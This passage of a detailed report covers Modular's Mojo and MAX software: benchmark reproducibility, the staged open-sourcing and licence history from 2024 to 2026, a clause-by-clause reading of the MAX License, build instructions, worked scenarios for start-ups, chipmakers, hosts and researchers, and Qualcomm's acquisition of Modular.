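| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | GPT-2 6.7 times as fast | Qualcomm's PyTorch software | No such comparison for a modern model |
| Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | No speed figures | None | Everything |

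The evidence indicates that Modular's engineers can tune Mojo kernels to match or beat a vendor's library on selected work, and on more than one kind of chip. It doesn't show that an untuned kernel will be fast everywhere, and the Oak Ridge results for Hartree–Fock are a clear counterexample, at least for the Mojo of mid-2025.

In other projects, the speed lost to portability has varied widely. *High-Performance Portable GPU Primitives for Arbitrary Types and Operators in Julia* (2026) summarises earlier studies of portable GPU frameworks, in which the loss ranged from 5% to a factor of three. In PyTorch's *Hardware-Agnostic Models in vLLM* (September 2026), vLLM's new portable layers came within 3.4% of the speed of its native ones on the H100, averaged over three models. Even so, vLLM's developers are writing separate model code for particular chips, because they consider it necessary for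 top speed on the newest GPUs.

No rival engine is best on all hardware either. For one DeepSeek model, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists vLLM on the B200 and SGLang, another open source server, on the MI355X. MAX would be valuable to a company that owns both chips if it came close to the best engine on each.

### What outsiders can rerun

The Oak Ridge tests are the easiest to repeat. Godoy and colleagues published all their code under the MIT licence, and most runs take less than a minute. The code would first need updating, because Mojo 1.0 merged several pointer types into one and newer builds no longer have the `LayoutTensor` type that the stencil uses. A rerun would show whether Modular has fixed the atomic operations on AMD chips.

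Anyone with an MI355 can also repeat the matrix multiplication test, since both Modular's kernels and AMD's library are public. For Gemma 4 on the B200, outsiders can run MAX against vLLM, but they can't check the 15% figure exactly without knowing Modular's load and number format. They could already run this comparison before October 2026 with the ready-made packages. Now that Modular has published the compiler and runtime, they can also change a fusion rule or the memory planner and measure how much each contributes.

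The results for MiniMax and OpenRouter depend on private traffic and settings. A customer can time Modular's cloud service but can't tell how much of the speed comes from the software and how much from the hardware. Speed tests on TPUs and Qualcomm's accelerators must wait until Modular publishes those backends.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an independent benchmark of MAX built from the October source. The tools for a fair one exist. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* compares chips and serving frameworks through public, reproducible runs and uses a model that Modular also serves. Running MAX with the same settings would show how its throughput and latency compare with those of rival frameworks on the same chip.

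## How the code was opened in stages from 2024 to 2026

Modular took just over two and a half years to publish the code that outsiders can now build and benchmark. During that time, Apache 2.0 covered the published parts, and Modular's own licence covered the SDK (software development kit), the ready-built package that also contained the closed parts. The SDK licence often mattered more to users, because the open parts were of little use without the closed ones.

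| Date | Code that Modular published | Terms for the parts still closed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | Core modules of the Mojo standard library | Earlier SDK terms |
| 28 August 2024 | None | No reverse engineering, no competing AI services, supported hardware only |
| 23 April 2025 | None | Commercial production free on CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and on up to eight other devices |
| 6 May 2025 | Kernels, model server, rest of the standard library | As in April |
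| August to November 2025 | Python interface to MAX, in stages | Same device limits |
| 20 March 2026 | None | Revised text, with a "Powered by Modular" duty and no ban on competing services |
| 18 August 2026 | Mojo compiler and tools | No device limits for MAX |
| 22 October 2026 | Graph compiler, runtime, backends for CPUs and GPUs | MAX License |

### Why Modular opened Mojo slowly

Users began asking for the source code soon after Mojo appeared in 2023. In a Discord thread from that year, *Will Mojo eventually be fully open source?*, one user feared that Modular would put key features behind a paywall once the language became popular. Another suggested that Modular at least publish a formal grammar so that volunteers could start building tools. Lattner disagreed, writing that the team was already "being crushed by interest, usage, and community" and that more debate would slow its work.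 Modular had no formal specification to publish, and Lattner did not want to attract people who would mistake an unfinished language for a finished one. But he promised that Modular would begin opening the code by the end of the year.

Modular began opening the code three months late, starting with the core of the standard library. *The Next Big Step in Mojo🔥 Open Source* (2024) explained that the company chose the Apache 2.0 license partly for its patent grant, which legally protects users and contributors. The license's LLVM exceptions also free developers from having to acknowledge Mojo in programs built with it.

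The closed compiler made the library awkward to work on, because a library change might depend on something Modular had just changed in the compiler. Modular therefore started releasing nightly builds, ready-made copies of the latest compiler that contributors could use to test their changes. It also published the library's commit history and ran its automated tests in public. Modular said all this was expensive to set up, which may be why it opened the code one part at a time.

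Lattner's arguments explain why Modular did not want to review outsiders' patches, but they are a weaker reason for keeping the compiler's source secret. In another Discord thread, *Will Mojo ever become Open Source?*, a user named Miki Vanoušek pointed out that a company can publish code without accepting changes to it. Vanoušek added that many people want to see the source and a suitable licence before they spend time learning a language. When Modular published the compiler in August 2026, it did not yet accept patches.

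In December 2025, Modular wrote that reaching Mojo 1.0 would allow it to open the compiler as promised. Modular released version 1.0 on 11 August 2026 and the compiler's source a week later. In its announcement, it argued that small design teams find the "soul" of a language better than committees do, but need feedback from a wider community.

In 2023, a user called andrei asked Lattner whether people would ever be able to run every valid Mojo program without proprietary code. Lattner replied that Modular had not yet formalised its plans. On 18 August 2026, this became possible for programs that run on an ordinary CPU.

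### The 2024 licence and "Competitive Activity"

Modular's *MAX & Mojo Community License* (2024) applied to anyone who downloaded the SDK or developed software in Mojo. It barred users from modifying or reverse engineering the SDK, so an engineer who disassembled the graph compiler to find out why a model ran slowly would have broken the licence.

Developers could distribute parts of the SDK inside their own applications, but only for hardware that MAX expressly supported. A company that wanted to run such an application on a chip of its own design had to ask Modular for permission in writing, and Modular could refuse for any reason. The licence kept this condition after Modular published the kernels' source under Apache 2.0 in May 2025. A chipmaker could then adapt the kernels to its chip, but still needed Modular's permission to ship an application that relied on the rest of MAX.

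The licence also prohibited any "Competitive Activity" without Modular's written permission, meaning the sale of public services whose primary purpose was to provide AI infrastructure to third parties, including training, inference, hosting and data processing. Software for internal use was exempt. A product that did not compete with Modular when its developer wrote it stayed exempt even if Modular later entered its market.

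Users were unsure what this covered. In *Exploring the legal limits of MAX*, Pun asked whether an engineer who deployed AI systems in the cloud for an employer would violate the licence. A volunteer called Darkmatter answered that the rule was meant to stop Amazon, Microsoft or Google from selling "MAX as a service" without paying, and that a company should be safe if only its own staff worked with MAX. Darkmatter also thought that OpenAI could use MAX to train a model but not to run ChatGPT.

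The text is unclear about that last case. It lists inference services only as a kind of infrastructure for third parties, and a chat application arguably has a different primary purpose. Pun did not object to paying for software, but complained that nobody could tell when payment would be due, which left users feeling that Modular might change the terms later.

### Free on NVIDIA, limited elsewhere

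Modular admitted in *A New, Simpler License for MAX and Mojo* (2025) that users had found the old terms restrictive and confusing. Many had not known which parts cost money. The new licence made research, hobby and other non-commercial use free on any device. Commercial production use was free without limit on x86 and ARM CPUs and on NVIDIA GPUs. On other chips, a company could use up to eight devices before it needed a separate agreement.

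The limit counted those other chips together. A company with 1,000 NVIDIA GPUs and eight AMD GPUs owed nothing, but one with five AMD GPUs and four TPUs was over the limit. At first the limit had no practical effect, because MAX did not support any of those chips. After MAX officially added support for AMD's data-centre GPUs in June 2025, the limit was roughly one server, since these GPUs usually come in groups of eight.

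This was an odd rule for software whose main attraction is that it runs on chips from several makers. A company that used MAX to move from NVIDIA to AMD would have lost its free licence at the ninth GPU. In the spring of 2026, qdaicho asked in *MojoLang and MAX Open Source & Licensing Clarification* whether there was any technical reason for treating NVIDIA differently, and what would happen to someone who exceeded the limit. Modular replied that it was working on the matter.

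The licence made each user responsible for monitoring its own device count, and it separately forbade circumventing any limits in the software. The reason for limiting free use on other platforms was probably commercial. Modular had written in May 2025 that wider use on those platforms required agreements with their vendors about how to distribute MAX, and a free, unlimited licence would have given AMD, for example, less reason to sign one.

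Qualcomm's offer to buy Modular made the rule even stranger. In June 2026, Kausch remarked in *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?* that the separate tier for other chips would become "weird" once MAX supported Qualcomm's hardware. Without a change, customers could have used any number of NVIDIA GPUs for free but only eight accelerators from Modular's parent company. In August, Modular announced that it had removed device limits from the MAX licence.

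### "Powered by Modular"

In its 2025 announcement, Modular asked commercial users to share their logo and a short story about their project. In the version of the licence dated 20 March 2026, Modular (2026) required any organisation that used the software in commercial production to notify it within 30 days of going live and to let it use the organisation's name and logo in marketing. The organisation also had to display "Powered by Modular" prominently in the main user interface of each product that included the SDK, or in the product's documentation or marketing material if it had no interface.

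The duty raised questions for people who publish software for others to build on. In May 2026, Synaptic724 asked in *General Licensing Question* whether businesses that used a planned package containing Mojo code would have to display the words too. The package would come under two licences, one proprietary and the other the AGPLv3, an open source licence with strict rules on sharing source code.

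A Modular employee replied that each party was responsible for its own use. Someone who only installed or tested the package had no such duty, but a business that put it into a commercial product did. Synaptic724 could choose any licence for the package's own code but could not apply it to Modular's components. If the package only listed Mojo as a dependency, a note about Modular's terms was enough, but bundling parts of the SDK brought further conditions. The employee could not say in a forum reply whether a particular AGPL distribution would be compatible with those terms.

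The confusion was understandable, because the repository's README at the time carried an Apache 2.0 notice but also put the "usage and distribution" of Mojo and MAX under the Community License. A developer could download an open source kernel and still have to accept the Community License to compile it.

In another forum thread, *How much does it cost to use Modlar products?*, a user read the Community License as "viral" and said that anyone shipping closed-source software should talk to Modular first. The licence did not require developers to publish their own source code, so that reading was too strict if this is what "viral" meant. But it did require them to distribute their applications under terms consistent with Modular's, so some of the restrictions passed on to their customers.

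The same user believed that the ban on offering AI inference services still applied. It is absent from the March 2026 text, which differs from the 2024 version in several other ways:

| Subject | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI infrastructure to others | Only with written permission | No specific ban |
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Modifying the software | Forbidden for the whole SDK | Forbidden for the parts shipped in applications |
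| Applications on unsupported hardware | Only with Modular's approval | Only with Modular's approval |
| Number of devices | No limit in the text | Eight in commercial production, apart from x86, ARM and NVIDIA |
| If Modular discontinued the SDK | The right to use it ended | Users could keep using it but not redistribute it |

The change in the last row partly addresses Pun's worry, since a company could no longer lose the software merely because Modular stopped offering it. Modular could still end the licence of anyone who broke the terms or took part in legal action against it. The restrictions on reverse engineering and hardware mattered most to chipmakers, and the licence still contained both five months before Modular released the Mojo compiler.

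### Getting the code and building it

Mojo and MAX share one GitHub repository, called `modular`. Modular builds both with Bazel, an open source tool that works out which parts of a large project need compiling and reuses earlier results for the others. With GitHub's command-line tool installed, a developer can download the repository, build the Mojo compiler and run a program with it as follows:

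```bash
gh repo clone modular/modular
cd modular
./bazelw run --config=build-mojo KGEN:mojo -- run hello.mojo
```

Here `bazelw` is a script in the repository that starts Bazel, `KGEN:mojo` is the compiler, and `hello.mojo` stands for the developer's own program. The option `--config=build-mojo` makes Bazel compile Mojo from the local source code, including any changes the developer has made. The following command does the same and then runs the standard library's tests:

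```bash
./bazelw test --config=build-mojo mojo/stdlib/test/...
```

The three dots are part of the command and tell Bazel to include everything below that directory. Someone who is changing only the library can replace `build-mojo` with `prebuilt-mojo`. Bazel then downloads the latest nightly compiler instead of compiling one.

In August 2026, Modular said that developers still needed the ready-made compiler to customise MAX's kernels or models. That guidance predates the release of the graph compiler and runtime, so developers should check the repository's current documentation before trying to build everything from source. The command `./bazelw query //max/...` lists the parts of MAX that Bazel can build or test, and `./bazelw build`, followed by a name from that list, builds that part.

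For anyone who doesn't want to compile MAX, PyPI's *MAX*, the download page for the official Python package, gives a command that installs it with all its optional parts:

```bash
pip install "max[all]"
```

The package has no Windows version. Windows developers can use Mojo through WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs, and Modular is working with Microsoft on native Windows support for Mojo.

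Developers who change the source can also use a ready-made package for comparison. If a model fails with both the package and an unmodified build of the same version, their changes are not the cause.

### Which contributions Modular accepts

Modular has accepted outside changes to the standard library since March 2024. Contributors make changes in a fork, their own copy of the repository, then submit a pull request asking Modular to adopt them. The easiest changes to get accepted are bug fixes with a test that reproduces the fault, and speed improvements that leave the code readable. For larger changes, contributors first submit a written proposal, and one of the library's leads decides on it.

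Modular published other parts before it was practical for outsiders to contribute to them. In May 2025, it was still building the review and testing systems it needed for outside changes to the kernels. When it published the last Python modules that autumn, it was still setting up the automated tests. Such tests matter because a change that speeds up a kernel on one chip can break it on another, and few contributors own all the hardware that MAX supports. By January 2026, outsiders had contributed whole models to MAX, including BERT and Mamba, according to Modular.

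Modular was more cautious with the Mojo compiler. In August 2026 it said that AI coding tools meant it had to handle contributions carefully, and it aimed to accept compiler patches by the end of the year. It opened the compiler to outside contributions sooner than planned, with Mojo 1.1 on 17 September, and began moving more of its own development into the public repository. Articles from August, such as Borisov's *Mojo Programming Language Goes Fully Open Source*, are therefore out of date on this point.

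Modular began by accepting bug fixes for the parts of MAX that it published in October. A developer can submit a fix for the memory planner, for example, but should ask on Modular's forum before starting a larger project, such as a new kind of fusion or a backend for another chip.

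## What the MAX License allows and forbids

Modular's *MAX License* sets the terms for the graph compiler, the runtime and the published backends. It is a contract in nine sections, which the company last modified on 21 October 2026. The text is too new for court decisions, and by early December no lawyer appeared to have published an analysis of it, so any interpretation of unclear wording rests on the text alone.

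### Rights to modify and distribute MAX

Section 1.1 grants a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence to copy MAX, modify it and distribute the modified version as object code. Developers can charge for their version and choose the terms for their own additions. They must include a readable copy of the MAX License, which still applies to the parts that came from MAX. They don't have to publish their changes or show them to Modular. They can run MAX on any number of devices from any maker.

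Under Section 1.2, a developer may distribute MAX inside an application, again as object code, if the application has "material additional functionality" beyond the included parts. Modular did not define "material". A program that transcribes doctors' dictation and files the results in patient records would clearly qualify, while one that only starts MAX's model server under a new name probably would not. The section also limits the permission to "certain portions" of MAX without listing them.

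The MAX License does not clearly allow people to distribute unmodified copies of MAX, for example from their own download site. Section 1.1 lets them distribute "Derivative Works", meaning works based on or derived from MAX, and Section 1.2 lets them distribute applications. Read literally, these sections give a clearer right to distribute MAX with one changed line than to distribute it unchanged. But other clauses mention "redistributed versions of MAX" and people who receive it "in original or modified form" from third parties, so Modular seems to have expected some distribution of unmodified copies.

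Only Section 1.3 permits developers to publish modified source code, and they must do so in a fork of Modular's official repository "to contribute to a Modular project". This permission depends on the purpose of the fork, so a developer whose fix Modular rejects has probably done nothing wrong by publishing it. The text does not specify how long a developer may work in public before submitting anything, or whether the developer must take down the fork after a rejection.

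The MAX License does not restrict the Apache-licensed parts of MAX, and Section 1.5 protects rights Modular granted earlier. Anyone who obtained the Python interface under Apache 2.0 in 2025 can keep using and publishing that copy on those terms, even if newer copies are released under another licence.

### Duties that come with those rights

Users must preserve Modular's notices and must not suggest that Modular made or approved their modified version. They must also tell Modular in writing about any known or suspected violation of the licence, and "reasonably enforce" the terms of their own products. For example, if a customer extracts MAX from a company's application and resells it, the company must tell Modular and take reasonable steps against the customer. The duty to report also covers violations by people who are not a user's customers, so on a literal reading, a hobbyist who suspects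 a stranger of breaking the licence must report it.

The user bears most of the financial risk. Modular provides MAX without a warranty, has no duty to fix it, and limits its total liability to $100. Section 7 requires users to defend and compensate Modular and its affiliates, which include Qualcomm, if a third party claims that the user's application or modified version of MAX infringes its rights. The section sets no upper limit and makes no exception for disputes over Modular's own code, so a small company could in theory have to pay for a dispute over code it did not write or change. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but a company that ships MAX to many customers should have a lawyer review it.

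Under Section 3.2, Modular and its affiliates can use any feedback without restriction or payment. The definition of feedback includes "changes to MAX", which probably covers code as well as suggestions. If so, a contributor's fix to the memory planner could end up in a closed Qualcomm product, while other developers could use the same fix only under the MAX License.

### AI as a reader of the source code

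Section 1.4 forbids using MAX, or any portion of it, as training data or other input for an AI system "in order to produce software that reimplements or substitutes for MAX". The ban applies even if the new software contains no literal copies of MAX. People may use AI tools to read, analyse, improve or explain MAX, and to write their own software that runs on it or works with it.

| Use of AI | Reading of the text |
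|---|---|
| An assistant explains how the compiler plans memory | Allowed |
| A coding agent makes the graph compiler faster | Allowed, as an improvement |
| An agent writes a backend that works with MAX | Allowed |
| A company trains a general coding model on public code that includes MAX | Probably allowed, because the aim is not to replace MAX |
| An agent rewrites only the memory planner, for use in another framework | Unclear |
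| An agent reads the graph compiler and writes a rival to it | Forbidden if the result substitutes for MAX |
| An engineer reads the source and writes a rival without AI | Outside this clause, though copyright law still applies |

The memory planner is a hard case because the ban covers "any portion" of MAX as input but applies only if the output replaces "MAX". A new memory planner replaces only one part. Modular could argue that replacing one part is enough, and a developer could argue that it isn't.

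This clause responds to a real threat, since a capable coding agent can rewrite a large program in different words, which may leave the owner unable to prove copying. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), Asahi Linux, the project that brings Linux to Apple's own chips, replaced the permissive MIT licence with a stricter open source licence in November 2026 after discovering "license laundering" with the help of a language model. Modular addressed the same problem with a specific prohibition, which may be hard to enforce because Modular would have to show that someone gave MAX to an AI system and why.

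Modular's general *Terms of Use* (2026) count "AI-Derived Works" as derivative works. The MAX License defines derivative works separately, without mentioning AI, and does not refer to the general terms. A program that an AI system wrote after reading MAX is therefore not automatically a derivative work under the MAX License, even where the ban in Section 1.4 applies.

### Usage data

Users accept that Modular may collect data about how they use MAX. Modular owns this data, which the company and its affiliates may use and distribute for any purpose. Modular's privacy policy covers personal information instead. The definition of usage data includes "telemetry, usage, and other data" about interactions with MAX. It doesn't clearly exclude the text that users send to a model, although nothing in the licence shows that Modular collects such text.

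Operators can turn off at least some of the data collection. Modular's *environment variables* reference page, which predates the October release, lists a setting called `MAX_SERVE_DISABLE_TELEMETRY`. It defaults to 0, so the model server sends data to Modular until the operator sets it to 1. The licence doesn't forbid this change. Since users may modify MAX, they can presumably also remove the code that sends the data, and they can read the source to check what it sends.

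### Patents

A developer needs both copyright and patent permission, because copyright protects the text of a program and a patent can cover the method it uses. In Section 1.6, Modular grants a free patent licence to use, sell and pass on MAX "as delivered to You by Modular". A user who sues anyone claiming that MAX infringes a patent loses this licence.

The words "as delivered" make the express patent licence narrower than the copyright licence. Modular lets people modify the graph compiler and sell the result, but the express patent licence covers only the version Modular delivered. If Modular has a patent on a way of fusing operations and a developer extends the code that does this, then on a narrow reading the patent licence no longer covers that part of the program. The developer could answer that Modular can't grant a right to sell modified versions and then use its patents to stop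 the sales. Courts in some countries would probably accept this argument, but a company making a large investment may not want to depend on it.

Anyone who receives MAX inside someone else's product has a similar problem, because Modular did not deliver that copy. Patent law often protects buyers after an authorised sale, but the licence has no clause about this protection.

On a plain reading, the licence gives users no rights to patents that Qualcomm itself holds. It names "Modular" as the party that grants patent rights and does not mention affiliates there, although it does include them among those who may use customers' data and feedback. A competing chipmaker would have good reason to ask for a written licence to Qualcomm's patents.

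### Termination and later versions

Section 5 ends a user's rights upon a "material breach of any provision". Modular doesn't have to send a warning or give the user time to correct the breach, and the licence gives no examples of a material one. Publishing the whole modified compiler would probably count, but forgetting to include one copy of the licence text probably wouldn't. The licence doesn't specify which country's law applies or what happens to a company's customers if the company loses its rights.

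Modular can change the license terms, but only for later releases. If it introduced stricter terms in March 2027, for example, a company could keep using MAX 26.7 under the October terms. The company would have to write its own security fixes, though, because Modular's later fixes would come under the new terms.

This protection is weaker than it would be under an open source licence. When HashiCorp put its Terraform tool under a more restrictive licence in 2023, users continued developing the last open source version in public as OpenTofu. Users of MAX 26.7 could keep modifying their copies privately, but they could maintain a shared public source tree only to contribute to a Modular project. Modular may well change the terms, since it wrote in October that it expected its approach to licensing to "continue evolving".

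### Section 3.3: a mark that hosts must use but need permission to use

Cloud hosts have an extra duty. It applies to an organisation that commercially deploys MAX "as a hosted or managed AI training or inference service" for other organisations. Such a host must use the words "Modular Accelerated", the matching logo or another mark that Modular chooses. The procedure has several steps:

1. The host downloads the mark from a "Brand Portal", a website for which the licence gives no address, and accepts the portal's terms of use.
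2. It follows Modular's brand guidelines, which Modular can revise at its sole discretion.
3. It sends Modular all the materials in which the mark appears.
4. It waits for written approval before using the mark.

Modular may refuse approval, or cancel it later, if the proposed use violates the portal's terms or the guidelines. The licence still requires the host to use the mark in that case, even though the host has no permission to use it. The licence sets no deadline for Modular's answer and does not suspend the requirement while the host waits.

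The licence can plausibly be read in two ways. Under the mild reading, the host must correct its materials and try again, but does not break the licence while it waits or after an unjustified refusal. This fits the stated grounds for refusal, which concern how the host uses the mark, not whether Modular likes the host. Courts are also often reluctant to let a party benefit from a failure it caused. Under the strict reading, a host may not offer its service until it can display an approved mark. If a missing mark is a material breach, the host could then lose the right to use MAX.

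Modular's November 2024 trademark policy, written for an earlier licence, let the company withdraw permission "at any time, for any reason" and prohibited uses that could harm its reputation. If the portal's terms contain similar clauses, the apparently limited grounds in Section 3.3 would offer little protection.

It is also unclear which companies count as hosts. A company that sells access to language models through an API plainly does, but one that sells accounting software with a built-in chatbot probably doesn't, because its customers are buying the software, not inference. The clause covers only services for other legal entities, so a service for private individuals doesn't have to use the mark. But a corporation that runs MAX for its subsidiaries might have to if it charges them, because each subsidiary is usually a separate legal entity.

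### The licence against the Open Source Definition

To meet the Open Source Definition, a licence must satisfy all ten of its criteria. The results below apply only to the parts of MAX under the MAX License, and several depend on how one reads the text.

| Criterion | Relevant terms in the MAX License | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free redistribution | No fees, but no clear right to include unmodified MAX in a collection of software | Doubtful |
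| 2. Source code | Recipients may not freely redistribute the source | Fails |
| 3. Derived works | Developers may distribute modified versions only as object code | Fails |
| 4. Integrity of the author's source code | No general right to distribute changes as patches | Fails |
| 5. No discrimination against persons or groups | Only organisations have the duty to use Modular's mark | Probably passes |
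| 6. No discrimination against fields of endeavour | People may not use MAX as AI input to build a substitute | Fails |
| 7. Distribution of the licence | Some hosts must accept further terms | Doubtful |
| 8. Not specific to a product | Source forks must serve a Modular project | Doubtful |
| 9. No restriction on other software | No conditions on programs that people distribute alongside MAX | Passes |
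| 10. Technology neutrality | The ban on producing substitutes applies only to AI | Doubtful |

The second criterion is enough to decide the question, because it requires that people be allowed to distribute a program as source code as well as in compiled form.

The fourth criterion allows a compromise that might have met Modular's concern about incompatible versions. A licence may forbid people to distribute modified source files if it lets them distribute patches, small files that list the changes, with the original source. It may also require a different name for modified versions. The MAX License's rule against implying Modular's endorsement is compatible with this criterion. However, a patch to the graph compiler normally repeats lines of the original and is itself a modified work in source form, and Section 1.3 doesn't clearly cover a patch published separately from a fork.

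The ban on AI-made substitutes violates the Open Source Definition in a different way, by restricting what people may do with the software rather than how they may pass it on. Under the definition's sixth criterion, a licence can't exclude any purpose, including competition with the software's owner. The licence would therefore still not be open source even if Modular permitted all source forks.

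### Apache 2.0 and the Business Source License

The Business Source License, or BSL, is a well-known source-available licence from the database company MariaDB. It restricts almost the opposite things from the MAX License:

| Question | MAX License | Apache 2.0 | BSL 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company use the software in commercial production? | Yes | Yes | Only if the owner adds permission |
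| May anyone publish modified source? | Only in forks for contributing to a Modular project | Yes | Yes, under the BSL |
| Does it contain an express patent licence? | Yes, for MAX as delivered | Yes, from every contributor for its contributions | No |
| Does each version become open source later? | No | It already is | Yes, after four years at most |
| Must some users display the owner's mark? | Yes, some hosts | No | No |

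A cloud company would often prefer the MAX License to the BSL, because it can go into business without checking whether the owner allows production use. Researchers and volunteer communities would often prefer the BSL, which lets them share modified source immediately and tells them when the software will become open source, a date Modular has not set for MAX.

Modular's definition of a derivative work closely resembles the one in Apache 2.0 but omits its exclusion for works that remain separable from the original or merely link to its interfaces. This makes it harder to tell whether a separate program that calls MAX counts as a modified version of it. Apache 2.0 requires users to compensate the software's owners for legal claims only if they choose to offer their own customers a warranty or similar promise.

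### A start-up that ships an application

Suppose a start-up sells the dictation program described above, which hospitals install on their own computers. MAX compiles models on the user's machine, so the program contains both the graph compiler and the runtime. The start-up pays Modular nothing and doesn't have to display Modular's mark, because it sells an installed product rather than a hosted service. It includes the licence text and keeps the notices, and its customer contract has to leave the MAX parts under Modular's terms. Since its customers are hospitals, it should also turn off telemetry.

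The requirement to distribute MAX as object code is awkward because MAX is partly written in Python, and developers usually ship Python programs as readable source. The start-up can ship readable source for any Python files under Apache 2.0, so it needs to check the licence header in each file. A thread on Modular's forum about licence compliance for a Python package that uses MAX was already active on 23 October, the day after the release.

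The start-up could avoid some of this by leaving MAX out of its installer and having each hospital download it from Modular. Each hospital would then have its own contract with Modular. A Modular employee drew a distinction between dependencies and bundled software for Synaptic724, and it still makes sense under the new text, because a company that distributes no part of MAX does not need the right to distribute it.

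A start-up that sells only compiled models has a weaker position. The exceptions in Mojo's Apache licence cover parts of Mojo that end up in a compiled program, but the MAX License has no such rule for the graph compiler's output. If a compiled model contains pieces of MAX, its seller would have to argue that the model itself is the "material additional functionality".

### A chipmaker with a private backend

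A chipmaker can write a MAX backend for its own accelerator and sell both MAX and the backend with the chip. It no longer needs Modular's approval for unsupported hardware, and it can keep the backend's source secret. Its engineers may use coding agents to write the backend, because a backend extends MAX rather than replacing it. They would break the licence if they gave the agents the graph compiler's source and asked them to write an in-house replacement.

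The licence limits how the chipmaker can share its source code. A large customer may want the backend's source to debug a crash. If the engineers started from Modular's NVIDIA backend, their version is a derivative work, and the chipmaker can give the customer only object code. If they wrote a separate plugin with no MAX code, the chipmaker has a good argument that it can publish the source, but the licence's broad definition of a derivative work leaves some doubt. It is also unclear whether the chipmaker can send modified source to an engineering contractor, because the licence has no exception for contractors. The chipmaker can share new kernels with anyone if it bases them on the Apache-licensed library.

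The patent terms are the main obstacle. A new backend changes MAX from the form Modular delivered, and a company that competes with Qualcomm gets no express licence to Qualcomm's patents. The MAX License is enough for a prototype, but the chipmaker would be wise to negotiate a separate patent agreement before mass production.

### A cloud host

A cloud company that uses MAX to sell other businesses access to language models would have needed written permission under Modular's *MAX & Mojo Community License* (2024), because its service would have been a "Competitive Activity". Under the October licence, the company can start without paying a fee, modify MAX and keep every change secret. Its customers receive only the model's answers, so it doesn't distribute MAX and the rules about object code hardly affect it.

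The duty to use Modular's mark affects companies that host models, and Modular, which decides on approval, also sells hosted models through Modular Cloud. A careful host would apply well before launch, keep a copy of the guidelines in force at the time, and ask Modular to confirm in writing that it may operate while it waits for approval. It would also prepare to move to another model server, because losing the licence would stop the whole service.

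### A researcher who publishes a modified compiler

A doctoral student who adds a new kind of fusion to the graph compiler may want to publish a paper with code that others can check. The licence has no clause against publishing benchmarks or describing how the compiler works, so the student can publish the paper. The student can also release the modified compiler as object code, which would let other researchers repeat the measurements but not properly inspect the change.

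The student can publish the source only under Section 1.3, which allows a public fork if its purpose is to contribute the new fusion to MAX. The student should first ask on Modular's forum whether the company would consider the change, and keep the answer as evidence of the fork's purpose. The wording does not cover a fork that exists only to accompany the paper. It probably doesn't cover a permanent copy in a research archive either, which many conferences encourage, because that copy is not a fork of Modular's repository made to contribute to a project.

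Section 1.1 allows public display of modified versions "in object code form", so the grant does not cover showing ten lines of modified source on a slide in a conference talk. Copyright exceptions for quotation or fair use would probably protect the student, but they vary between countries. If the student can implement the same idea as a change to a kernel or to the Mojo compiler, they can publish all of that code under Apache 2.0 without asking anyone.

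## Qualcomm's ownership and the dispute over who should control the stack

The MAX License leaves most decisions about the graph compiler and the runtime to Modular, which since July 2026 has belonged to Qualcomm, a seller of AI chips. Qualcomm announced on 24 June that it would buy Modular. The purchase closed on 28 July, according to Qualcomm's quarterly report (Qualcomm, 2026), and the company announced the completion the next day. Other chipmakers now have to decide whether to support a common platform that a competitor owns.

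### Why the reported price varies

Qualcomm paid in its own shares, so the dollar value of the deal changed with its share price. In June, Qualcomm expected to issue up to 19.2 million shares. Rooprai and Varghese (2026), in *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push*, multiplied that maximum by the last closing price and got $3.92 billion, which implies about $204 a share. According to finanzen.at, the stock had fallen 8% the day before, so the same calculation one day earlier would have given about $4.26 billion.

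At closing, Qualcomm issued about 18 million shares and put the value of the deal at roughly $3.1 billion, or $172 a share:

June: 19.2 million × $204 ≈ $3.92 billion

July: 18 million × $172 ≈ $3.10 billion

The smaller number of shares explains about $0.25 billion of the difference, and the lower share price explains the rest. The July figure is the better estimate of what Qualcomm paid, although some articles written after the deal closed still use the June figure.

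The July total includes 4 million shares, worth about $700 million, for certain executives who have to stay for four years. Qualcomm will record part of that as pay, so the purchase price in its accounts will be below $3.1 billion. Even so, Qualcomm paid far more than Modular's valuation nine months earlier. Reuters' *Qualcomm nearing deal for AI chip startup Modular, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) states that investors had valued the company at $1.6 billion. NAND Research, an industry analyst firm, called the price steep but thought the software and the team were scarce enough to justify it.

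### What Qualcomm gains

Qualcomm still depends on phones. In the quarter to 28 June, handset chips brought in $5.1 billion, a fifth less than a year earlier, out of total revenue of $9.9 billion. On its July earnings call, Qualcomm (2026) forecast data-centre revenue of $5 billion in fiscal 2027 and $15 billion in fiscal 2029. Its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, admitted that this business was only beginning and that investors wanted more proof.

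To reach those figures, Qualcomm has to sell accelerators to companies whose engineers write for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Peddie argues that Qualcomm's chips have no chance with developers locked into CUDA, and that Qualcomm was never going to earn much from compiler licences. If software moved easily between chips, customers would choose by speed, power consumption and cost, which would suit Qualcomm better.

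Qualcomm also wants its own new chips to run well from the start. In its June announcement, Qualcomm (2026) promised "optimal day-zero performance" on its future AI hardware and praised Modular's "vendor-neutral" developer community. Prompt support for Qualcomm's chips and vendor neutrality are compatible in principle, but they compete for the same kernel engineers' time. Lattner will feel this tension most, because Qualcomm (2026) made him its Executive Vice President of Advanced AI Software and Platforms when the deal closed, while Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud continued as separate brands.

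Qualcomm wants one layer of software from personal devices to the cloud, including the Snapdragon desktops that Modular mentioned in August. MAX already runs on Arm CPUs. The AI unit in a Snapdragon belongs to the same Hexagon family as the cores of the Cloud AI 100, so Mojo should be able to target it through LLVM as well. The Snapdragon's Adreno GPU would need its own backend.

Most Snapdragon PCs run Windows, which Mojo does not yet support natively, and few people would wait minutes for a laptop to compile a model. Qualcomm could avoid the wait by compiling models in advance, since MAX can compile on one machine for a chip in another. Neither of Qualcomm's two press releases on the acquisition gave a date for Snapdragon support.

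### Modular's case for keeping control

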